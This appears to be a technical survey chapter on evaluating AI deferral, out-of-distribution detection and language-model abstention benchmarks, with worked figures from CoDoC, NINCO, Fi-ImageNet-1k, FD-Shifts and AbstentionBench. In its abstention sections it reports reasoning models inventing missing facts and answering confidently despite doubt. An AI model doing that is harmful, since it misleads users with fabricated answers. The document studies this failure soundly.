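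A deferral rule can beat random deferral and still be worse than not deferring, so the evaluator should also compute the system's gain in accuracy over the model or the person alone, whichever is more accurate. A system that beats both shows complementarity. No deferral rule can exceed the model's accuracy plus the share of all cases that the model gets wrong and the person gets right.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) reports these comparisons for a 4-billion-parameter language model. The model reads an article about a randomized trial and classifies an outcome as increased, decreased or not significantly different. Li sent the questions it was least certain about to a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, rather than to a person. Li registered four deferral rates before testing on 1,218 questions. The small model alone answered 92.7% of them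 correctly, and Gemma answered 87.5% correctly.

| Share deferred | Lowest top probability | Learned rule | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| 30% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 91.1% |
| 50% | 87.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

Deferring 10% of cases produced about 8 more correct answers than the small model alone, but Li gives no interval for that difference, so it may be due to chance. At 30% and 50%, deferring the least certain cases did worse than deferring cases at random.

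With 20% of questions deferred, the small model made only 25 errors on the 975 answers it kept, a selective risk of 2.6%. Gemma was wrong on about 76 of the 243 deferred questions, or 31%, although its average error rate was 12.5%. The small model would have been wrong on about 64 of them. An evaluator who assumed Gemma's average error rate for the deferred questions would have predicted a system error of 4.5%, but the true figure was 8.3%. The evaluator could not have predicted this gap from the small model's ECE, which was only 0.017.

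Li found no detectable difference between the learned rule and top probability at any deferral rate. All the intervals for the difference lay between a loss of 0.48 points and a gain of 0.41. Gemma was right and the small model wrong on only 37 questions, while the small model was right and Gemma wrong on 100, so a learned rule had little to gain and few examples to learn from. This is weak evidence about deferral to people, since two language models may share more errors than a model and a radiologist do.

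Using information about the second decider helped. When the system deferred the 20% of questions on which Gemma was most confident, accuracy was 92.6%, almost a percentage point higher than when it chose questions by the small model's top probability. But this method requires Gemma to answer every question first, and its accuracy was still no higher than the small model's alone.

### Workload, delay and error by subgroup

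Workload is the number of human readings per case. It can differ from the deferral rate because one deferred case may need two readers and sometimes a third to settle a disagreement.

Delay can grow much faster than workload. Suppose a hospital takes 100 scans an hour and its radiologist can read 10. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and reading times, if $\lambda$ scans an hour are referred, each takes $1/(10-\lambda)$ hours on average, including the wait. At a deferral rate of 8% that is 30 minutes. At 9.5% it is two hours, and at 10% the queue grows without limit. DeSalvo and colleagues note that the cost of consulting an expert can include such delay.

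A heavy workload can also raise the person's error rate. Bary and colleagues give fatigue as a reason to limit referrals, and cite several methods that do so. The evaluator should therefore measure $e_{\text{person}}$ at the deferral rate the system will have in use, because an estimate made under a lighter workload may be too low.

System error, deferral rate and delay can all vary between groups of patients, so the evaluator should report each by group. A group with a low error rate on its accepted cases can still have a high system error if most of its cases go to staff who do badly on them. Fairness was one of the original motives for learning to defer, but not every method enforces it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) states that its method has no fairness constraint, and warns that the pattern of deferrals in a lending system could reveal applicants' demographic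 traits.

### CoDoC

An earlier test in medicine measured both accuracy and workload when a system called CoDoC chose between a diagnostic model and clinicians. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe CoDoC in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in July 2023. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and learns from the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case.

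CoDoC uses these to estimate how the scores are distributed for each combination of diagnosis and clinician's opinion, and smooths the estimates. It then finds the scores at which the clinician does better, given a chosen balance between missed disease and false alarms, and defers those cases. Smoothing made little difference with plenty of data, but CoDoC did better than a direct search for thresholds with fewer than 1,000 cases to learn from.

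The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women from two English screening centres, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. These centres normally use double reading, in which two readers examine each mammogram and a third opinion may settle the result. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who are cleared.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
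|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

In both of these settings, CoDoC deferred to double reading. The specificity setting would have spared about 200 women a false alarm and reduced the readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports a 25% drop in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%. The sensitivity setting found about 14 more cancers and raised about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues call the specificity of this setting "non-inferior", but their margin of 0.05 would have allowed the false-alarm rate to rise from 3.9% to 8.9%.

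In a test on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, deferral to a radiologist improved the specificity of three of five commercial models by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, without a significant loss of sensitivity. It did not improve the two strongest models. To find out whether a better rule could have, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral directly to the test cases. Even with that advantage, the system was barely better than either model alone. An evaluator can run the same check before building a deferral system. If a rule fitted to the test cases gains almost nothing, a rule that uses the same score but is fitted without those cases will not gain much more.

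The breast cancer results also varied by age. For women over 70, the diagnostic model had significantly lower specificity than the human reader. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases, although it was not given their ages. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but CoDoC did not outperform the reader.

All these results come from old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the setting as "hypothetical". The readers had examined every mammogram in their ordinary work, whereas with CoDoC they would see only the deferred ones and might know that the model had passed them on. These differences could raise or lower their error rate, and only a prospective trial can measure the effect. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a user study by Bansal and colleagues in which a better AI model made the human-AI team perform worse.

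### Measuring the causal effect of deferral

Outside an archive, the evaluator rarely has both the person's and the model's answers for every case. Deferred cases are harder than accepted ones, so in the first example, the radiologist's 15% error rate on deferred cases and the classifier's 2% on accepted cases do not show that the classifier is the better reader.

Palomba and colleagues analyze deferral like a medical treatment. Each case has two potential outcomes, one if the model answers and one if the person does. For a deferred case, the effect is 1 if only the person is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 otherwise. If the model can run silently on deferred cases, the evaluator can compute this effect for each one and average the results. For Li's deferral of 20%, the average effect is $(64-76)/243$, or about −5 percentage points. Multiplying this by the deferral rate gives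 the change of −1 point in overall accuracy.

Sometimes the model's answers on deferred cases are unavailable, for instance because the owner won't show them to an outside auditor. The evaluator can then use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of the deferral threshold. Suppose the model is right on 84% of the cases it narrowly keeps, and staff are right on 90% of those it narrowly defers. If the cases are otherwise alike, deferral raises accuracy by about 6 points at the threshold. If referrals take few resources, the system should probably defer slightly more.

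This estimate applies only at the threshold, not to much harder cases. It requires each party's expected accuracy to change smoothly there, and enough cases nearby to measure it. Both methods also assume that deferring one case does not affect the result of another, which would be false if deferrals lengthened the queue or tired the radiologist.

### Choosing one decider or combining both

Deferral uses only one party's answer for each case, which can waste information. Pugnana and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely labels, each determined by a different combination of two yes-or-no facts. Suppose the labels are diagnoses, and the model knows one fact from the patient's vital signs while the doctor learns the other from the patient's history. Each narrows the diagnosis to two possibilities and has to guess between them, so each is right half the time. No rule that chooses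 between them using the model's information can do better than 50%, even though the two facts together determine the diagnosis.

Their alternative, learning to ask, trains a second model that takes the doctor's input as well as the original data. The system requests that input where it expects the largest reduction in loss, up to a fixed budget. A budget of 20% would let it ask about at most a fifth of patients, and it would ask about fewer if it expected no benefit from the rest. In their experiments, this did better than learning to defer when the expert supplied more information than just an answer. An evaluator who has both the model's and the expert's answers should therefore include a combined prediction among the baselines, because a system that beats each one alone may still do much worse than one that combines them.

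A prediction that combines a model's probabilities with a person's single answer needs its own calibration check. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that common ways of combining the two do not preserve the person's calibration. One widely used method assumes that the person's answer is independent of the model's output given the true label. As the model approaches the ideal predictor, this assumption fails and the combined probabilities become less well calibrated.

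## Building and reading out-of-distribution detection benchmarks

The error rates and guarantees described so far apply only to cases like those in the test set. In use, a classifier trained on ten species of bird will eventually receive a photograph of a bat. It has to answer with one of its ten species, so it will be wrong however high or low its confidence, and the error will go unnoticed unless the system rejects the photograph. Benchmarks for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection measure how well a score separates such inputs from those that resemble the training data.

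### The standard design

The evaluator takes the classifier's own test set as the familiar inputs and one or more other datasets as the OOD inputs. For images, the familiar set is usually ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. A detector gives each input a score, which should be higher for familiar inputs. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, use the two standard measures:

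- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input has a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD one. The calculation is the same as for failure AUROC, but it compares familiar with OOD inputs instead of right with wrong predictions.
- FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better.

"FPR" stands for false positive rate. Most researchers in this field count "familiar" as the positive result, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts as familiar. *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) uses the term for the opposite mistake, a familiar input that the detector flags.

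Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different FPR95. Suppose one detector scores 80% of the OOD inputs below every familiar input and the other 20% above every familiar input. Its AUROC is 0.80 and its FPR95 is 20%. Another detector spreads the OOD inputs evenly among the lowest-scoring 40% of familiar inputs. Its AUROC is also 0.80, but its FPR95 is 87.5%, because a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar inputs rejects only an eighth of the OOD ones.

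Most detectors work with a classifier that has already finished training. The simplest uses the largest softmax probability, the same score that many systems use for ordinary deferral. Others use the features, the numbers a network computes just before its final layer. If $e(x)$ is the feature vector of input $x$, $\mu_c$ the average for class $c$ in the training data and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the features, the Mahalanobis detector gives the score

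$$s(x)=-\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

The score is high if the input is close to the average of some familiar class, after allowing for how much each feature normally varies.

### New classes and familiar classes that look different

An input can be unfamiliar because of semantic shift, which means it belongs to a class the classifier doesn't know. It can also be unfamiliar because of covariate shift, which means it belongs to a known class but looks different, for instance because a camera used by day now runs at night. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. Meerkats and house numbers are both semantic shifts, but a meerkat is a near out-of-distribution (OOD) input because it is a new class in a similar context, while a house number is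 a far one. An ape of a kind missing from the training data is a covariate shift, and the classifier can still label it correctly.

This matters for deferral. Every answer about a new class is wrong, so the system should always reject the input, but rejecting a correctly classified night-time photograph only adds work. Benchmarks differ on what a detector should do with such a photograph. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a shared test platform with results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1k, includes a "full-spectrum" test in which images with a changed appearance count as familiar. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead count covariate shifts among the things to detect. A detector that flags every snowy photograph would do well on their test and badly on the full-spectrum one. (For language models,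 questions without an answer raise a similar problem and have their own benchmarks.)

### Familiar objects in the OOD set

*In or Out?* (2023) examined the datasets commonly used as OOD sets for ImageNet-1k. In some of them, more than half of the images contained an object from one of ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes.

Such contamination can reverse a ranking. Suppose half of the images in an OOD set show familiar objects. A detector that rejects every true OOD image and accepts 95% of the familiar ones has an FPR95 of 47.5%. A worse detector accepts 20% of the true OOD images but only 60% of the familiar ones. Its FPR95 is 40%, so the benchmark ranks it higher.

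*In or Out?* introduced NINCO, a cleaner set of 5,879 images from 64 classes. Its makers inspected every image by hand, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Published NINCO scores can differ slightly because the original study computed each measure per class and averaged the results, while pooling all the images gives different values, according to a note in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.ninco*.

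Even careful annotators find it hard to tell whether an image is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it contains nothing from a dataset's classes. In a recent project to relabel the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1k, experts marked 474 as belonging to none of the classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues had annotators recheck these using reverse image search and descriptions from a language model. The annotators found an object from a known class in 197 of them, confirmed 205 as OOD and could not decide on 72. They also checked 2,123 images that the experts had marked as uncertain. In total, they found that 655 of the validation images (1.3%) were OOD, although ImageNet benchmarks treat the whole set as in-distribution. These 655 images now form a benchmark called Fi-ImageNet-1k.

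### Differences in style

An OOD set from another source usually differs in style as well as content. If its photographs are sharper or more tightly framed, a detector can separate them from ImageNet without recognising that the objects are new. Rozumnyi and colleagues see this risk in NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, a hand-checked set of 31,807 images from 637 classes.

The remedy is to take the familiar and unfamiliar classes from one dataset. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, made ImageNet-X by splitting ImageNet-1k into 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar classes. They split closely related classes between the two halves, so the dalmatian is familiar and the Great Pyrenees, another dog, is not.

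Fi-ImageNet-1k also avoids imported images, and it is much harder than NINCO. For EVA02-L, a strong image classifier, with the best of 21 detectors on each benchmark, FPR95 was 3.8 times as high on Fi-ImageNet-1k as on NINCO. This ratio does not isolate the effect of style, because people had already mistaken the Fi-ImageNet-1k images for a familiar class, and more than half show a close relative of that class, such as another breed.

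### Tuning on the test shifts

Developers often adjust a detector until it does well on the standard OOD sets, but the gain may not carry over to other shifts. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the Mahalanobis detector using only the combinations of features that best separated a given OOD set from ImageNet. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one classifier, the combinations chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals. An operator who doesn't know which shift will come cannot choose the right combinations in advance. Picking the best of 21 detectors separately for each benchmark also depends on knowing the shift, so the EVA02-L figures are optimistic.

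Supposedly new test classes can also appear in a model's training data. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection on which some classifiers train before they specialise in the 1,000 classes. These classifiers had already seen the supposedly new classes, and Li and colleagues found that they had a much higher AUROC than similar classifiers, although accuracy hardly differed. For a model trained on images from the whole internet, an evaluator can rarely establish that any class is new, only that it is missing from the list of permitted answers.

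### Results on newer benchmarks

Noda and colleagues tested nine detectors based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. MCM uses only the names of the familiar classes, while the other detectors in the table also use text representing everything else. The common OOD sets are older ones such as iNaturalist, and the hard ones include NINCO. iWildCam contains wildlife camera photographs, with some animal species treated as familiar and others as new.

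| AUROC | Common OOD sets | Hard OOD sets | ImageNet-X | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| NegLabel | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| CLIPN-A | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| NegPrompt | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The detectors were nearly tied on the common sets, but a different one did best on each of the other sets. NegPrompt ranked first of the nine detectors on ImageNet-X and last on iWildCam. No detector had an AUROC above 0.57 on satellite images. When Noda and colleagues added images with a changed appearance to ImageNet-X, every detector's AUROC fell by 4 to 7 points, but their ranking barely changed.

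In other comparisons, too, no detector is best everywhere. Mondal and colleagues compared 21 methods and report that only their own was in the top three for every dataset and classifier, but nobody else seems to have checked this result yet.

Rozumnyi and colleagues combined the 21 detectors with eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested them on Fi-ImageNet-1k, the newest of these benchmarks. The lowest FPR95 was 64.4%. They also tried models like CLIP with lists of labels from outside ImageNet, but no combination got below 51%. With 655 OOD images, an FPR95 near 64% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

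The iWildCam results show a larger problem, which is that neither AUROC nor FPR95 counts wrong labels on the familiar photographs a detector accepts. NegLabel had the best AUROC there, but it works with a CLIP classifier that correctly named only 8% of familiar animals at known camera sites and 15% at new ones. At the FPR95 threshold, at least 84% of the familiar photographs NegLabel accepted would have a wrong label.

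### What the benchmark leaves out

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on the proportion of inputs that are OOD, so they are easy to compare across test sets of different sizes. However, the operator's results depend heavily on that proportion.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases are OOD and a detector has an FPR95 of 20%, close to the best NINCO figure implied by the EVA02-L comparison. Suppose also that the classifier is wrong on 8% of the familiar cases the detector accepts.

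| | Cases | Deferred | Accepted | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Familiar | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 | 752 |
| Total | 10,000 | 575 | 9,425 | 772 |

Only 80 of the 575 deferred cases, or 14%, are OOD, so a reviewer who expects novel cases will mostly see familiar ones. With the same detector and threshold, 94% of deferred cases would be OOD on a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and OOD inputs.

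The 20 accepted OOD cases are less than 3% of the 772 silent failures, so even a perfect FPR95 of 0 would leave 752. A second detector might have an FPR95 of 60%, three times that of the detector in the table, and also defer 495 familiar cases, 250 of which the classifier gets wrong. The detector in the table catches only about 40 such errors because it defers familiar cases regardless of whether the classifier is correct. Despite its worse FPR95, the second detector would let through 60 OOD cases and 542 familiar errors, a total of 602 silent failures instead of 772, with 40 fewer referrals.

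The ranking of the detectors changes with the share of OOD cases. If more than about 5% are OOD, the detector with the FPR95 of 20% has fewer silent failures. An evaluator therefore needs a rough estimate of that share before choosing between the detectors, and an OOD benchmark doesn't provide one.

### Scoring all failures together

Jaeger and colleagues made the general case against the standard design at ICLR 2023. The stated purpose of most OOD detection papers is to prevent classification failures, but the standard benchmark tests whether an input is an outlier. It rewards a detector for accepting familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If it also treats covariate shifts as OOD, it rewards the detector for rejecting shifted inputs that the classifier gets right.

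"A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification" proposed scoring every method by how well it separates right from wrong predictions under a range of distribution shifts, and introduced the FD-Shifts benchmark to do so. The benchmark compares 13 confidence scores from four research fields whose methods had rarely been tested against each other. It uses the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which some of the same researchers later proposed replacing with the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC).

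No method from the literature beat the softmax score across the whole range. The table compares the softmax score with the Mahalanobis detector for a large pretrained classifier, with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data.

| AURC, lower is better | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| New kinds within known classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Corrupted images | 0.069 | 0.083 |
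| New classes from CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet (far) | 0.255 | 0.222 |

The specialised detector does better only when the classes are new. Jaeger and colleagues write that OOD methods lead on far shifts but lose nearly all of that lead on near ones. In their results for this type of classifier, Mahalanobis did slightly better than this, with the lowest AURC on three of the four near shifts. On the fourth, new species in iWildCam, it was the worst method, with an AURC of 0.360 against 0.267 for softmax.

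Results on FD-Shifts don't establish how many silent failures a system will have. For new classes, Jaeger and colleagues leave out the familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so that they don't dilute the result. The score then also depends on the arbitrary mix of inputs. If half of the inputs belong to new classes, a perfect detector still has an AURC of 0.153, but if only 1% do, its AURC is nearly 0. The scores are therefore useful for comparing methods within a row, but not for comparing rows.

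They also found that rounding can make the softmax score look worse than it is. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, very high probabilities round to exactly 1, so those cases can no longer be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10 this happened to 82% of the large classifier's scores, and its failure AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.86. Storing the raw outputs in 64-bit precision before the softmax largely restores the ranking.

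### Whether detectors can recognise novelty at all

Jaeger and colleagues criticized the goal of detecting novel inputs. Li and colleagues accept that someone may want to do this, but argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes cannot do it reliably. Softmax scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which familiar label to assign, and feature scores measure whether the features are unusual, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

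Training pushes a classifier to learn features that distinguish its own classes, but not other features. Li and colleagues trained one on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance. Detectors can also mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones. ImageNet photographs that show several objects get uncertain scores although they are familiar, and softmax-type scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

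Larger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the models' features, with each image labeled as familiar or OOD. Even for the largest model, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 0.05 below a perfect score. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. Most detectors also score well below the linear classifier.

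One popular remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier on a set of outlier images as well. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'),u)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is log loss, $u$ gives every class the same probability and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. The second term teaches the classifier to be unsure about them. In an experiment with a small network trained on CIFAR-10, this improved the detection of most new-class datasets. But the network became less accurate on ordinary test images, and on familiar classes with a changed appearance its accuracy fell by more than 10%.

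An OOD benchmark would measure only the improvement. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 cases in the earlier example had a changed appearance, and accuracy on them fell by 10 percentage points. The classifier would make 100 more errors, which equals the total number of OOD cases. The system might defer some of these errors, because the classifier's confidence also falls, but each deferral takes a reviewer's time. The experiment used one small architecture, so the size of the loss may differ for other architectures.

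Modelling the familiar data directly, with a generative model, does not avoid the difficulty. If $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input $x$ is OOD as

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})}$$

A generative model estimates only the denominator of the second fraction. Estimating the numerator requires assuming what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, which the operator doesn't know.

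### Uses that need novelty detection

Some operators need to know that an input is novel even if the classifier labels it correctly. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain why for self-driving vehicles and similar machines in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Engineers argue that such a system is safe within a stated operational design domain, the set of conditions for which they designed and tested it. The argument doesn't apply outside this domain, so the system has to detect when it has left. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, even though the training data may contain too few examples of that sign.

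Detection can also reveal a fault that affects many later cases, such as a camera that has started to blur. Jaeger and colleagues accept a narrower version of this point, since they exempt anomaly detection with no classifier whose failures could be counted. This is a stronger reply to their objection to detection as a goal than to Li and colleagues' objection, because a car's need for a novelty detector does not make the available ones reliable.

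Kozyra and Reinert take a middle position and measure only the part of a shift that affects the model. If $f$ is the model's output, $p$ the density of the training data and $q$ that of the new data, their measure is

$$\int q(x)\;\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\;dx$$

The measure is large when the data moves in directions that change the output quickly, and 0 when it moves only in directions that leave the output unchanged. In a simulation with shifts in different directions, the measure rose and fell with the model's prediction error, while a score based on density alone stayed almost constant. But if the model is equally sure of its answer everywhere around an unfamiliar input, $\nabla f$ is close to 0 there, so by the formula a confident mistake adds almost nothing to the measure.

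For a system that defers, the choice between the two detectors in the 10,000-case example depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The detector with the FPR95 of 20% accepts 40 fewer OOD cases but 210 more errors on familiar cases. Ignoring the small difference in referrals, it is the better choice only if accepting an OOD case does more than about five times as much harm as an ordinary error. That could well be true for a vehicle outside its domain, but is less likely for a platform that sorts holiday photographs.

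## Building and reading abstention benchmarks for language models

A language model should abstain when a question has no answer as posed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model should also abstain when a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, such as a little-known person's birthday.

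The two cases need different tests. Whether the dosage question has an answer depends only on the question, so an evaluator can label it once for every model. Whether a model knows a birthday depends on the model, so the evaluator has to measure how often each model answers correctly. With more knowledge, a model would no longer need to abstain on the birthday, but the dosage question would still have no answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real-world questions have no answer.

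### Pairing unanswerable questions with answerable ones

A model that replies "I don't know" to everything is perfect on a test made only of unanswerable questions. The evaluator therefore adds answerable ones, ideally of the same kind, and computes three measures:

- Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.
- Precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions.
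- F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall.

F1 still favours refusal more than it seems to. If a share $\pi$ of the questions is unanswerable, a model that always abstains has an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, which is 0.67 when half the questions are unanswerable. F1 also depends on the mix of questions, as the example of two hypothetical models, E and F, illustrates.

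| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on unanswerable questions | 90% | 60% |
| Abstains on answerable questions | 30% | 5% |
| F1 if half the questions are unanswerable | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| F1 if 5% are unanswerable | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Model E wins on a balanced benchmark but loses badly where unanswerable questions are rare, because most of its abstentions there are needless. The figures in the first two rows don't depend on the share of unanswerable questions, so they are the ones to report.

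### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench, released in June 2025, combines 20 datasets that together contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the datasets from a shortlist of 82 and grouped them by six kinds of question. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Kind | Why the model should abstain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | Is there life outside the solar system? |
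| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is the world chess champion? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on one's viewpoint | Is it wrong to lie to protect a friend? |
| Underspecified context | The facts supplied are incomplete | The dog's dose |
| Underspecified intent | The question has several readings | Who won the final? |

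Some of the benchmark's questions are adapted from existing mathematics and science tests, using problems that give some facts before the final question. The original problem is the answerable version, and deleting those facts makes the unanswerable one, so the two differ only in the missing information. Each question's label is the same for every model, except for the stale questions, where the label depends on when the model's training data ends.

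Kirichenko and colleagues count as an abstention any reply that withholds a direct answer, including one that only points out what is missing. A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, classifies each reply as an abstention or not. They focus on recall because they found precision was generally high.

AbstentionBench tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Abstention recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger versions of Llama abstained no better than smaller ones. Models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to abstain better on mathematics problems with missing facts, but worse on questions whose answers had changed.

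The most cited result is that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. Kirichenko and colleagues found this by comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, with similar models that lacked this training. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Allowing longer reasoning generally raised accuracy but made abstention worse. Reasoning training was not the only comparison to show a drop. The developers of the Tülu 3 series released a checkpoint after each training stage, and the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, also reduced abstention. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 24% figure is weak evidence about reasoning models trained since mid-2025.

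### How reasoning models fail to abstain

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models on unanswerable mathematics problems from a dataset called SUM. The prompt explicitly told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they abstained on only 17% to 54% of the problems.

Some of the models that failed invented the missing information and gave a complete solution, while others kept returning to the same difficulty until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. A benchmark that records only whether the model abstained treats both failures alike. For deferral the difference matters, because a program can detect a reply that ends without an answer and send the case to a person, whereas an invented solution would pass as a normal answer.

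Liu and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal activations. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy, so the models had information that they didn't use in their replies. But the probes were trained on SUM's artificially altered problems and may partly have detected signs of the alteration.

The same experiments show why the answerable half of a test matters. For the smallest Llama-based model, an existing method that stops reasoning early raised abstention on SUM from 17% to 36%, but accuracy on answerable problems fell from 62% to 55%. Liu and colleagues' method, which monitors the activations and intervenes when they suggest a flaw, raised abstention to 61% and lowered accuracy by only one point.

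Abstention rates also vary with how a dataset's makers created its problems. The strongest model, Qwen3-14B, abstained on 54% of the problems in SUM and 82% of those in UMWP, a set of easier word problems. It gave a correct reason for abstaining on 48% of the SUM problems, so a few of its correct abstentions there were based on a wrong reason.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Benchmarks usually score answerable questions by accuracy, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center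 for AI Safety and Scale AI (2026) present it as a successor to tests on which models already score above 90%.

The preprint proposes to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, and to state this rule in the prompt. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

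This is positive exactly when $p>t$, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above $t$. For $t=0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The preprint mistakenly has 2, which the journal version corrects.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$, and one with a 70% chance has $0.7-0.3\times3=-0.2$.

A single penalty tests only one confidence threshold. Suppose a model accurately estimates its chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions: 95% on 500 of them, 80% on 300 and 40% on 200. If it follows the rule, it gets these results.

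| Threshold $t$ | Penalty | Coverage | Selective risk | Score | Score if it always answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 20.5% | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80% | 10.6% | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 80% | 10.6% | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 50% | 5.0% | 0.25 | −1.05 |

Each threshold gives one point on the model's risk-coverage curve, and sweeping the threshold traces the whole curve. Scores at a single penalty can hide a large difference between models. Another model might assign the same 89% confidence to all 800 answers in the first two groups and be right on 89% of them. At a threshold of 0.75 it gets the same score as the first model, 0.46. At 0.9 it abstains on every question and scores 0.

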